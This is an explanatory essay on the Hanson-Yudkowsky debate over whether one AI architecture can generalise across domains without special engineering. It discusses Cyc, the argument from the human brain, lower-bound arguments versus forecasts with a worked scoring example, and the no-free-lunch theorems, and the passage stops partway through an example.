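# Can general AI architectures succeed across many domains without special engineering? Lower-bound arguments and typical-case forecasts

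## What was the dispute about general learning systems?

In AI forecasting, the dispute over general learning systems concerns how much a single design can learn to do, and how much help it needs from engineers for each new kind of task. For example, a company that wants a computer system to design cars could build one only for that purpose, writing in the equations of drag and the results of crash tests. Or it could take a system that wasn't built with cars in mind and let it study what people know about them. The dispute is about whether the second approach can work, and whether the same system could also learn contract law and protein folding without new engineering for each.

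The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about general learning systems in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, and again in June 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts, a transcript of the live debate and a summary by Kaj Sotala as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Their wider dispute was over whether one AI project might improve its own system so fast that it suddenly outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson put the chance of this below 1 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. That scenario requires much more than a general learner, so the question of generality can be considered separately. Yudkowsky has since said that real systems proved more general than he had argued.

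### Architecture and content

Four terms are central to the dispute. The architecture of a learning system is its fixed design, which consists of its network, its training objective, and the procedure by which it learns or searches. Its content is the knowledge it holds, whether a person wrote it in or the system learned it from data. A domain is a family of tasks with its own rules and knowledge, such as Go, contract law or protein folding. Domain-specific tuning is human work that serves only one domain, such as hand-building features, adding special network parts, choosing data, shaping rewards or building custom tools. Adding a drag calculator to the car system is domain-specific tuning, while improving the system's memory in a way that would help a lawyer just as much is a change to the architecture.

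Hanson drew the line between content and architecture a little differently. He defines content as a system's small modular features and architecture as its most important and least modular ones (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 355), so a thousand small tricks inside a fixed design count as content. In 2011 he said that if a million little pieces made the difference between a weak mind and a strong one, he would call most of that difference content, though Yudkowsky might call it architecture. So some of the disagreement was about words. The rest was about how many separate things somebody has to get right, and whether that number grows with every new domain.

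Both men accepted that a machine would need to know something about cars to design them. Yudkowsky wrote that even a well-designed mind would need data, though less than a person needs. They disagreed about where the knowledge would come from and how much work people would have to do to supply it.

### The case for content

Hanson took his view in large part from Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist whose program Eurisko both debaters respected. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, and could apply them to themselves. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and changed it to "investigate cases close to the extremes." After a while it stopped finding useful changes. Lenat attributed this to how little knowledge the program contained, and Hanson agreed.

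Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project he started in 1984. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) describes it as the first large-scale database of commonsense knowledge. The staff coded facts by hand in a logical notation and planned to continue until the program had enough knowledge to ask questions, read, and learn for itself. In 1993, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called content the bottleneck of the whole field and the software around it mere scaffolding.

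Hanson defended this plan in his post "I Heart Cyc" (1 December 2008; Hanson and Yudkowsky, pp. 225–230). He thought AI researchers had been too comfortable starting every project from scratch and should have worked together to build one large stock of knowledge. He granted that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon, but he argued that no other source came close to it in size, scope and integration. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats.

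Yudkowsky thought Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. He argued that Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play just as well. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but nothing in it would have anything to do with Paris or France, because English-speaking readers had been supplying the meaning. Hanson answered that the same substitution would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation, and would be a terrible way to find out what the person knew.

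That is a fair reply to the test as Yudkowsky stated it. But it does not show that Cyc's symbols were connected in the way a speaker's words are, and later assessments find roughly this problem. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) calls Cyc impressive and says that it covers large areas of common sense, but also calls it brittle. Questions in ordinary language never quite match the precise concepts in the database, and developers find such a large collection of hand-made concepts hard to understand and use.

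The importing that Hanson expected has not become normal practice either. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* reports that Cyc continues, but developers who need commonsense knowledge still build it afresh for each project. It adds that commercially successful databases such as Google's knowledge graph mostly record relations among real-world entities rather than everyday common sense. This counts against Hanson's expectation about Cyc, but much less against his belief that content matters, since the same paper notes that language models, which hold their knowledge mostly in implicit form, do very well on tasks that require knowledge of the world.

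At Jane Street, Yudkowsky offered Cyc's failure to take off as a small piece of evidence against the content view. Hanson replied that nobody had ever known how much knowledge would be enough, and that Cyc apparently did not have enough yet. He may be right, but because the content view doesn't specify an amount, the failure of any particular database can't refute it. To that extent, Cyc's failure was weak evidence against the view.

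Hanson had made his boldest statement five days after the Cyc post, when he dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 341). He argued that cells, ecosystems and developed economies all need a great deal of good content as well as a good structure, and that minds would too.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether a growing child wasn't an example of a learner with raw data and a good architecture. Hanson said that a child also inherits a lot of genetic information about which patterns to expect, that parents direct its attention to the useful ones, and that "of course we just tell them lots of stuff too". Yudkowsky said this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that his AI would start with substantially less built in, and most of that would be assumptions about how to weigh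 evidence. Hanson agreed that well-chosen starting assumptions were the key part of what he meant by encoded information. By this point their views were fairly similar, but Hanson still claimed that good assumptions do not get a learner very far, and that an AI would have to find some way to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows.

### The case for a few insights

In a list of his own positions dated 11 December 2008, Yudkowsky identified intelligence with the ability to learn a wide range of subjects rather than with how much a mind already knows (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 406). He held that this ability comes mostly from architecture, and that architecture comes mostly from deep insights. His model of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects that lets a program revise its probabilities as evidence arrives. A program that can look for causal structure can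 do so in engines or in epidemics, so researchers have to discover the method only once.

In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that a builder would need about ten more insights of that size. He was sure that one would not be enough, and he doubted that the number reached a hundred. He got the figure by comparing what the reference works of cognitive science could already explain with what they could not, and he admitted that this was one of his less quantifiable arguments.

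He had a firmer reason for thinking that the design of a mind could be short. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90% of that to be junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the entire body, including the brain. This limit is also a slight problem for Hanson's view, because it caps how much content a baby can inherit through its genes. Still, 75 megabytes is enough to specify a very large number of small adaptations, so the figure doesn't show that a mind's design comes down to ten insights.

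Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, would together multiply its power by 2 to the twentieth, or about a million. He judged that this would still be nowhere near enough for one project to outgrow the world, and he may well have been right. But a system doesn't need such a large increase in power to be competent at both cars and contracts, so the calculation doesn't settle the question of generality.

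Hanson compared intelligence to New York, whose merits lie in thousands of details rather than in any one thing. A planner who laid out a better street grid in the desert would attract few residents. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is "more like a car", a machine with a certain design that does a certain job (p. 487). Neither analogy is evidence, but they have different implications for adding a domain. Hanson's suggests that each new domain needs its own work, as a city that wants a port has to build one, while Yudkowsky's suggests that a system that can handle one domain can usually handle another, as a car that can reach one town can usually reach the next.

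### The argument from the human brain

The human brain is the one working example of a design that serves many domains, and Yudkowsky came back to it repeatedly. On pages 361 and 362 of Hanson and Yudkowsky he describes it as adapted to a distant world without scientific arguments, computer programs or professions, and now at work far outside that world. His purpose in the passage was to show how much room there is for better minds. But the same remarks support an argument about generality, which we can set out as follows:

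1. People do physics, engineering and programming.
2. Natural selection did not select for skill in any of these, since none of them existed while the brain was evolving.
3. People share one brain architecture, so physicists do not owe their physics to machinery that other people lack.
4. Therefore at least one architecture reaches competence in domains for which nothing shaped it.
5. There is no reason to think that the brain is the only architecture that can do this.
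6. Therefore an artificial architecture could do it too.

Yudkowsky used textbook genetics to defend the claim that human brains share an architecture. If a piece of brain machinery needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one, the chance of one person having all ten is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1 per cent. Evolution can hardly build or maintain complex machinery that works so rarely, so any complex machinery in one healthy human brain is present in nearly all of them.

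The claim about selection is easier to attack. Selection surely favoured tool use, planning and guessing where a thrown stone will land, and a critic could say that engineering only extends these abilities. But if an ability to handle stones and spears extends to building jet engines, the architecture behind it is general in the relevant sense, so the objection concedes most of what the argument needs. The argument concludes only that a general artificial architecture is possible. It does not establish how much tuning the first ones would need.

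Hanson's main reply was that humans outstripped chimpanzees because of culture. He argued that language let people pass on what they learned, so insights accumulated instead of being lost when their discoverers died. Free hands and wide ranges gave early humans more use for such knowledge. Culture also yields only minor benefits until it has enough support, after which it yields a great many. On this account, explaining the human advantage doesn't require a large architectural advance, and a physicist's competence comes mostly from the thousands of people whose results the physicist inherited.

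Yudkowsky answered by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their brains have almost exactly the same areas, though some are larger in humans, and the two lineages split only about five million years ago, which is too little time for major new brain machinery to evolve. Yet that small difference in architecture keeps chimpanzees from doing any science. Exposure to human culture does not close the gap either. He cited Kanzi, an ape who picked up human skills as an infant while researchers were trying to teach them to his mother, but who did not go on to do science. Hanson thought the obstacle was social, since people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species, and most of the others refuse orders even when they are clever enough to follow them.

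Lack of domestication is a poor explanation of why a willing and well-taught ape like Kanzi never gets as far as algebra, though it may explain why no laboratory employs chimpanzees as porters. Kanzi is a single case, however, and we can't tell from his limits whether he lacked a better learning procedure or just a larger brain of the same kind.

Yudkowsky's own account of history provides a better argument for Hanson. On page 247 Yudkowsky treats human intelligence as roughly constant over the last ten thousand years. If so, then for most of that time people had the architecture needed for physics but had no physics. The architecture was not sufficient, and the missing ingredient was accumulated content. But the same fact also supports Yudkowsky, because physics did not need a new brain when it arrived. Each person has to learn culture anew, and a brain that can learn farming, law and physics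 in turn already contains a general learner. The cultural reply therefore adds a condition to the argument from the brain rather than refuting it, which is that the general learner must have access to what other people have found out.

Yudkowsky assumed that a capable AI could absorb human knowledge as people had left it, by reading the internet, while Hanson expected machines to manage prepared knowledge first. In a comment on Jotto999's (2022) post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Zack Davis quotes Hanson's forecast that AIs able to parse and use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to parse and use "random human writings". Davis thinks language models clearly falsified this forecast. It was the most open to refutation of Hanson's claims about Cyc, because it predicted which of two events would come first. Someone could reject it and still agree with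 Hanson that a mind needs an enormous amount of knowledge, since the mind could get that knowledge by reading.

Another reply to the argument from the brain is that the brain has many different parts. Hanson said in 2011 that a human head contains millions of algorithms and that computers were acquiring them slowly, a few at a time. Yudkowsky accepted that the brain has parts. He mentioned the fifty-two major areas on each side of the cortex, and in his closing remarks (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 491) he described a number of major systems that perform particular tasks and cooperate, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred small ones.

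A brain system for memory or vision is specialised in its function but general across domains, since surgeons and car designers both use it. A brain made entirely of such systems would still be an architecture that covers domains it never encountered during evolution. The objection would succeed only if the brain had separate parts for separate domains, and it has no part for contract law, for example. The objection does weaken the estimate of ten insights, because each major system might need several of its own.

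Yudkowsky also pointed to the common factor in intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Hanson replied that this correlation need not come from a single mechanism. People who are clever in different ways may marry each other, or a general feature of brain chemistry may help every part of the brain. Yudkowsky himself called the factor "pretty weak evidence".

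### The pattern of innovation

The rest of Hanson's case came from economics. He said at Jane Street that studies of innovation find most gains are small. Locomotives became faster and more efficient through many small steps, and most other devices that people have tracked improved the same way. Innovations with wide scope are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. "Intelligence" covers practically every mental task, so its scope is about as wide as possible, and Hanson saw no reason to expect a handful of ideas to produce it.

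Hanson thought the history of AI fitted the pattern. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had seen the same few architectural ideas return under new names. He adds (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 497) that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation, and that recent ones, such as the quiz-playing program Watson, came mostly from combining many small contributions. If old methods improve greatly on cheaper computers, new insights matter less than Yudkowsky supposed. But an old method that gets better at many tasks at once with only more computing power is itself a general architecture that needs little tuning, which counts against Hanson's view.

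In 2016, after Yudkowsky claimed that progress in computer Go supported his side of the debate, Hanson restated the argument in terms of software. He argued that a single firm can do well with a small, secretive team, and that one clever idea can transform one product. A nation cannot prosper that way because it combines the work of a great many firms, so no single idea changes it much, and refusing to share with others would hurt it badly. Similarly, large teams write broadly capable programs such as operating systems, and any one innovation matters less to such a program than to a narrow one. Hanson described human-level general AI as software with near-human competence across almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy, a range closer to a nation's than a firm's. He therefore expected such software to come from a great many teams that shared their work, and he regarded the Go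 program as an ordinary narrow product that happened to have made a large jump.

The inference from a wide range of abilities to a large number of separate innovations needs defending. It holds for an operating system, because programmers write different code for printing and for storing files, but it may fail for a learning system, because one learning procedure can produce many abilities if the data are varied enough. In that case, the breadth of the finished system is weak evidence of how many ideas went into it. The dispute was about whether AI would work this way, so the record of ordinary software could set a reasonable starting expectation but could not settle the matter.

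Hanson said he would reconsider if his opponents assembled a formal dataset of software projects and innovations, and showed that some subset of AI programs departed significantly from the usual pattern, with wider economic scope, more generality and larger jumps from single innovations. Both sides could then use these statistics to estimate the chance that one small team could get far ahead. The offer was fair and more specific than most in the debate, but it treats generality and sudden progress as one property. An architecture might prove extremely general while improving by small steps in the hands of thousands of people. For the question about the car, it would be more useful to record how many hours of human work each new domain required before the system became good at it.

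## How does a lower-bound argument differ from a prediction?

A record of how much human work each new domain required would test Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views only if we knew what each man had expected. Yudkowsky's expectation is hard to work out. He argued in 2008 that one architecture could cover many domains, and by 2021 he thought that real systems generalised more, with simpler designs, than he had argued for. He was right if his 2008 argument set a lower bound, but if it was a prediction, he guessed too low, as Hanson had.

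A lower-bound argument aims to show that a system can reach at least a stated level of performance or generality, so a higher result doesn't contradict it. A typical-case forecast describes what is most likely to happen, so a result far above it means the forecast was wrong.

### Four claims about one architecture

Suppose we pick 100 domains and let X be the number in which one architecture reaches expert level without engineers changing its design between domains. People could make at least four different claims about X, all of which might sound in conversation like "it will be quite general."

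The claim that some architecture can score at least 20 is an existence claim. It leaves open who will build the architecture and when. The argument from the human brain ends in a claim like this. Ten failed projects would make the existence claim less plausible, but only a proof that no such architecture is possible would refute it. A system that scored 20 would prove it just as well as one that scored 70.

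A cautious estimate is a deliberately low level with a probability attached. A forecaster might say that the best architecture in ten years is 90 per cent likely to score at least 20. (Statisticians would call 20 the tenth percentile of her forecast.) A score of 12 would count against her forecast but not refute it, because she expected to miss one time in ten. A long run of such estimates is a better test, since about ten in a hundred should miss. Thirty misses would mean she is overconfident, and none would mean she sets her levels too low. Scores of 21 and 70 would both be hits, and we can't tell from either what she thought most likely.

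A typical-case forecast can be wrong because the result is much higher or much lower than expected. The forecast may be a single figure, such as a median score of 40, or a probability for every possible score. If the forecaster thought scores above 60 very unlikely, a score of 70 counts against her forecast as much as an equally unlikely score of 5. A median alone is harder to prove wrong, because half of all outcomes should fall above it and she has not said how far above.

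Hanson gave a fuller answer than that in 2008, on a different subject. He had projected the future growth of the world economy from a few past jumps in its growth rate, and Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke. Hanson put the chance of a break between a quarter and a half, which would make it only "one or two bits of surprise" (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 24). An event with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and each halving adds another. Later readers can use his estimate to work out how much credit he should lose if the pattern breaks.

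A worst-case guarantee covers every case in a stated class. For example, it might be that the architecture will reach at least beginner's level in all 100 domains. If it stays below that level in a single domain, the guarantee is false, however well it does in the other 99. Expert level in 70 domains doesn't prove the guarantee, because the architecture could still fail in one of the other 30. The guaranteed level is usually far below ordinary performance, because most cases are easier than the hardest one. Learning theorists have proved strict limits on such guarantees, but an architecture with a terrible worst case can still be 90 per cent likely to do well in the domains that people care about.

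An argument for the existence claim, the cautious estimate or the guarantee is a lower-bound argument, because each sets a minimum without specifying how far the result will exceed it.

### A worked example

Three forecasters, A, B and C, give probabilities for X before anyone builds the system. A expects moderate generality, B expects very little and C expects a lot. The numbers are illustrative, since neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky put his views on generality in this form.

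| Forecaster | 0–19 domains | 20–59 domains | 60–100 domains | At least 20 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The architecture then scores 70. To compare two forecasters, we can divide the probability the first assigned to this result by the probability the second assigned to it. An observer should multiply their odds favoring the first forecaster over the second by this ratio.

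If we ask only whether X reached 20, A beats B by 4.5 to 1, because A gave this a probability of 0.9 and B gave it 0.2. C also gave it 0.9, so it ties with A. If we use the full forecasts, A's lead over B falls to 2 to 1, because A gave 0.1 to the range that contains 70 and B gave it 0.05. C gave that range 0.6, so it beats A by 6 to 1.

An observer who began by trusting all three equally would give A and C 45 per cent each and B 10 per cent if she judged them on the bound alone. If she judged them on their full forecasts, she would give C 80 per cent, A about 13 per cent and B about 7 per cent.

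A's lead over B shrinks when the forecasts are also judged on how far X went above 20. A put only a ninth of its probability for scores of 20 or more on the top range, which X reached. B gave much less probability to scores of 20 or more, but put a quarter of it on the top range. B therefore did better than A on this second question by 2.25 to 1, which reduces A's lead from 4.5 to 4.5 / 2.25 = 2.

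A forecaster can even be closer to the truth than a rival and still lose. If B moves 0.1 of probability from the middle range to the top one, B's forecast becomes 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. B still expects little generality, and A still wins by 4.5 to 1 on the bound. But B now wins by 1.5 to 1 on the full forecasts, because A put so much probability on the middle range.

Some scoring rules do reward near misses. For each boundary between the ranges, the ranked probability score compares the probability the forecaster put below it with what happened, then adds up the squared errors. Lower scores are better. With a result of 70, A scores 0.1² + 0.9², or 0.82, and the altered B scores 0.8² + 0.85², or about 1.36, so A still beats B. C still wins easily with 0.17.

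### Yudkowsky's later remarks

Yudkowsky's account of his own record puts him roughly in A's position and Hanson in B's, with the truth further out than either expected. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he counted the success of DeepMind's Go programs as evidence for his side. In about two years, programs had gone from being no match for professionals to far stronger than any human player. He added that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, the first of these programs, and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

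A lower bound gives no reason to bet against a high result, so Yudkowsky could hardly have based that bet on one. He must have held a typical-case belief that such fast progress was unlikely at the odds on offer, and that belief was wrong. He can still be right that the result favoured him over Hanson, provided that the result was even less likely on Hanson's view. Hanson did not accept this, since he had always allowed for large jumps in narrow products. The bet was also about speed, and Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, so his loss is little evidence of how much breadth he had expected.

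In 2021 Yudkowsky made a similar remark about generality itself, in the first of a series of written conversations about advanced AI with the researcher Richard Ngo. He said that Hanson had not thought something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should exist, because on Hanson's view a builder would have to train a system on many separate domains with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky thought reality had landed "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis", because GPT-3 had a simpler architecture than he had had in mind and generalised more than he had argued complex architectures should.

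That "should" is ambiguous. It could mean that complex architectures would generalise at least that far, which GPT-3 confirmed, or that they would probably generalise about that far, which was an underestimate. The second reading is suggested by his remark that he was very unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise. A high result would not have surprised him much if he had given it a substantial probability, so he seems to have expected less, whatever he argued in public.

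Judging forecasters by who is nearer to the truth on an axis also makes the comparison with Hanson look easier than it is, because it ignores how sure each one was. The altered forecast for B shows that the person further away can do better if he was less sure of his position, and Hanson did not say how much probability he gave to very general systems.

Yudkowsky came closest to describing his arguments as lower bounds in a September 2021 comment about a different claim. He was almost certain that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could go on to make itself vastly more capable. The further below that level an AI was, the less sure he became. He warned that this uncertainty was not evidence that AI would have to reach that level first, because reality could be much more extreme than the "sure-thing part" of his claim. He cited the 2010s as a precedent, when deep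 learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson.

As in any cautious estimate, the level at which he became confident differed from the level at which he expected the change to happen. However, he applied this distinction to the old debate thirteen years later, and a picture that events have overtaken sounds at least as much like a forecast as a minimum.

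### Why the claims came out low

In his second conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said this had happened because he had concentrated on his strongest answer to Hanson's objections, that an AI could improve its own design. He had missed that the objections could fail sooner and in a more boring way, when researchers made a system better simply by giving it enormous amounts of computing power. He thought his basic mistake was letting an audience that agreed with Hanson influence him. He had worked on how Hanson might be right and how to persuade the audience, and had neglected how reality might differ from his own beliefs in either direction.

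That is a believable account of how a debate produces lower bounds. Someone arguing with a sceptic needs to defend only the smallest claim that refutes the sceptic's position. If Hanson thinks X will stay below 20, Yudkowsky can win by making a case for 20, and he has no reason to say whether he expects 30 or 80. Yudkowsky said that an opponent who kept arguing for faster progress might have given him a chance to be "explicitly wrong".

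Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not worked out a two-sided forecast. He preferred to describe the mistake as a correct argument about the wrong subject, which he thought very different from a wrong argument about the right one. Ngo answered that the argument was incorrect because it relied on an unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted the point and said that people should learn to state such premises.

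Ngo's point applies to any argument used as a forecast, because a forecast has to allow for everything else that might happen. An existence claim doesn't have to, because if one route to a general system exists, it still exists after someone finds another.

Ngo later asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached human-level generality. Yudkowsky said that none especially came to mind, and that on his model of the future he was not supposed to know such things except in rare flashes of predictability. He credited Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction of what GPT-3 showed.

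So there may have been a real forecaster in C's position, who should gain more from GPT-3 than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky could consistently accept this and still doubt, as he did, that a much larger version of the same design would match human performance. Someone who starts at 20 to 1 against C and sees a result that favours C by 6 to 1 should still put the odds at more than 3 to 1 against.

### What Yudkowsky claimed in 2008

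Yudkowsky also told Ngo about an argument he remembered making to Hanson: people have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. For *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous reviewer 1a3orn searched the published debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but did not find the argument. 1a3orn also found no clear statement that simple architectures would generalise widely, and judged that Yudkowsky probably had not made that claim.

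He may still have made the prediction, since the book prints only some of the comments on each post and refers readers to the web for the rest, and the two men also talked in person. But nobody can score a prediction from someone's memory of it, especially when that person would get the credit.

The closest passage 1a3orn found is on page 277 of Hanson and Yudkowsky. There, Yudkowsky criticises a future he attributes to Hanson, in which many AIs each reach human level in one specialty and only all of them together can do everything a person does. He grants that a chess computer could beat people in an inhuman, specialised way. But he doubts that anyone could easily get humanlike performance at biology research without a whole mind, and he thinks such a mind could learn many other jobs. He compares the specialised AIs to a world economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

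This is a conditional lower bound on breadth. If a system can replace a person in one demanding job, it can also learn many others. Yudkowsky made this claim in advance, and a clear counterexample could refute it, such as a program that took over the work of research biologists but could learn nothing else. GPT-3 did not test the claim, because it could not replace a research biologist. The claim also doesn't limit domain-specific tuning or the complexity of the design. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out, it concerns an architecture's breadth, not its simplicity, and a mind with fifty intricate parts would satisfy it.

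1a3orn also asked whether believing in a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky does, means believing in simple architectures. Engineers need only a few fundamental insights to steer a rocket, but rockets are complicated machines, so the first belief doesn't imply the second. 1a3orn granted that the general tone of the debate favored Yudkowsky on this point.

In the discussion below *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader argued that old predictions have to be read in context. The reader thought Hanson's admiration for Cyc showed that he expected each skill to need a good deal of custom engineering, whether or not he ever made a claim that GPT-3 could disprove. Reading in context is a fair way to find out which of the two men expected more generality. But it doesn't tell us what probabilities they assigned, and without those we can put A and B in order but can't say how far out either man expected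 the truth to be.

Yudkowsky's remarks about method partly explain the lack of numbers. On pages 19 and 20 of Hanson and Yudkowsky, he distinguishes problems by how much we know about their causes. If every part is predictable, as with a moon rocket, engineers can calculate an unprecedented result. If a project resembles many earlier ones, it is safer to assume it will turn out as they did. But if the causes themselves have changed, he thought the best anyone could do was to reason about the new causes and draw "loose, qualitative conclusions" where the support heavily favored one side. He put AI in this last group. He was willing to say that technology ought to advance faster if researchers thought a million times faster, but not how much faster, so his conclusion gives a lower bound on the rate of progress but no upper bound.

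Three weeks later he wrote that he tried to ask whether a given possibility is allowed or prohibited, rather than what will happen (p. 375). He had sorted several possible futures for AI this way a few days before. In one of them, programmers with partial insight build a mind that does a number of tasks very well but can't handle redesigning itself, and they improve it smoothly by their own efforts, perhaps all the way to average human ability. He considered this possible but unlikely, and said that it would count against him to some degree. The development of AI up to GPT-3 looks more like this than the other paths he described. So by a standard he set in advance, this history counts slightly against his view of how AI would advance, even though it supports his view on generality.

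Yudkowsky doesn't call his argument about generality a lower bound in any of these passages. The "upper bound" he gives on page 403 is for how capable an AI must become before it can improve its whole design. In 2021 he used "lower bound" for how badly people should expect to lose to a hostile AI, reasoning that a cleverer machine could do at least as well as any plan a person can think up. As a description, "lower bound" fits his argument from the brain and the passage about toasters well, but it doesn't fit his bet on Go.

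### Can a bound fail if somebody names it afterwards?

A critic can object that anyone can escape from a bad forecast by calling it a lower bound once the result is known. Suppose A waits to see X before saying what kind of statement the original was. If X is 40, A produces the full forecast and claims to have given the result a probability of 0.8. If X is 70, A says it was only a bound and claims 0.9. These probabilities add up to 1.7, but X can't fall in both ranges, so an honest forecaster's probabilities for them could total at most 1. If X is 10, A can say the statement was only an existence claim and lose nothing.

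A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggested that if people still seriously debate how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, it may have been astrology. Astrologers are skilled at writing things that people will later interpret as correct predictions, which is a different skill from predicting the future.

A bound stated beforehand excludes some outcomes, so the objection works only against bounds named afterwards. When A gives 90 per cent to "at least 20", A leaves 10 per cent for lower values, where B put 80 per cent, so A loses to B by 8 to 1 if X falls below 20. How much A risks depends on where A sets the bound. A can gain from "at least 20" because B thinks it unlikely, but would gain nothing from "at least one domain", because B and C would agree to it.

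Before GPT-3, Yudkowsky had said that humanlike skill in one hard job would bring the ability to learn many others, and that the ability to learn came mostly from architecture. He had not said how simple the architecture could be, how little tuning it would need, or how many domains a system might cover before it reached human level in any demanding job. GPT-3 went beyond what he had argued on these points. He had set no bound on them that he could use in his defense, and he can't claim to have forecast them. He can say that GPT-3 fitted his view better than Hanson's, which is probably true. But that only compares A with B, and the example shows how much of A's lead can disappear when we count the whole forecast.

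Yudkowsky told Ngo that his model of intelligence ruled out very little, which limits how strongly evidence can favor it. Evidence favors a model over its rivals only when the model assigned more probability to what actually happened, and that probability has to come from other outcomes. In the same conversation, he did commit himself to an upper limit, saying he suspected that adding more layers to GPT-3's design would not be enough to produce a true general AI. If more layers alone had been enough, he could not have defended that suspicion by calling it a lower bound.

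### Which decisions need a full forecast?

A bound is enough for decisions that depend on a single threshold. For example, a company might plan to buy one general system instead of several special ones if the general system reaches expert level in at least 20 of the 100 domains. A and C both put the chance of this at 90 per cent, so they would give the company the same advice, and it doesn't need to find out who is the better forecaster. A legislature deciding whether general systems will be common enough to need any rules is in much the same position. A researcher who wants to refute the claim that every domain must have its own architecture needs only an existence claim.

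Decisions about amounts are different because they depend on how many domains to expect. If a government plans to retrain workers in every domain where the system reaches expert level, at the same cost for each, its budget depends on that number. Using the middle of each range, A expects about 41 domains and C expects about 61, so C would set aside about 50% more money than A, even though they agree on the bound.

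Lower bounds are least useful when the danger comes from high values. Suppose a safety measure helps only if X reaches 60, and costs 30 per cent of the damage it would prevent. C should pay for the measure because it gives this a probability of 0.6, while A gives it 0.1 and should not. Similarly, people who know that a river will almost certainly rise by at least a metre have a good reason to start building a flood wall, but to decide how high to build it they need to know the chance of a four-metre flood.

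## Can any learner do well everywhere without built-in assumptions?

No learner is guaranteed to beat guessing in every possible domain. David Wolpert proved this in the 1990s with the first of the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers regularly cite these theorems as a reason to build a special learner for each kind of problem. If that reading were correct, mathematics alone would support Hanson's view, without any evidence from trained networks.

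### The no-free-lunch theorem

The learner in Wolpert's theorem receives some inputs with their correct outputs and must guess the outputs for unseen inputs. The rule that connects inputs to outputs is the target function. Wolpert averaged over all possible target functions, counting each one equally, and found that every learner has the same average error on unseen inputs (for the usual ways of counting errors).

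Suppose the target is a yes/no function of three bits. Three bits form eight inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. A learner sees the answers for six inputs and must guess the answers for the other two, 110 and 111. Whatever the six answers were, exactly four functions agree with them. The table shows the scores of a learner that guesses "no" both times.

| Answer for 110 | Answer for 111 | Correct guesses |
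|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 0 |

The average is one correct guess out of two. A learner that guesses "yes" twice scores 0, 1, 1 and 2, which gives the same average, as do the mixed guesses. The average is the same even if all six known answers were "no", because the same four completions remain possible and count equally.

The result depends entirely on counting all 256 functions equally. Suppose instead that half of all problems have the same answer for every input (all yes or all no, equally often), and the other half are drawn at random, with equal probability, from the 256 functions. After six noes, a learner that predicts "no" for each remaining input will be right about 98.5 per cent of the time, while one that predicts "yes" will be right about 1.5 per cent of the time.

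In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says he uses the even average as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a description of the world. He shows more generally that how well a learner does depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. He warns that an uneven distribution of real problems isn't enough to justify a particular learner, since the unevenness might favour a different one.

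Wolpert's example is cross-validation, the standard method of holding back some data and choosing whichever method predicts it best. Averaged evenly over all possible problems, choosing the method that predicts it worst would work just as well. Hardly any scientist would do that, so scientists already assume that certain problems are more likely than others, though Wolpert says nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

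The theorem shows that some assumption has to come from outside the data, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had already agreed on when they discussed what a child inherits. It doesn't favour specialised designs over general ones, since both need a world that suits them. Averaged over all functions, a program with the equations of drag written into it also does no better than guessing, because hardly any of those functions have anything to do with drag.

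A system can't avoid the need for built-in assumptions by learning them from earlier problems, because choosing assumptions for the next problem is itself a learning problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves this with the same counting argument and illustrates it with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Every day nature tests all of them on one number, and only those that return the number unchanged survive.

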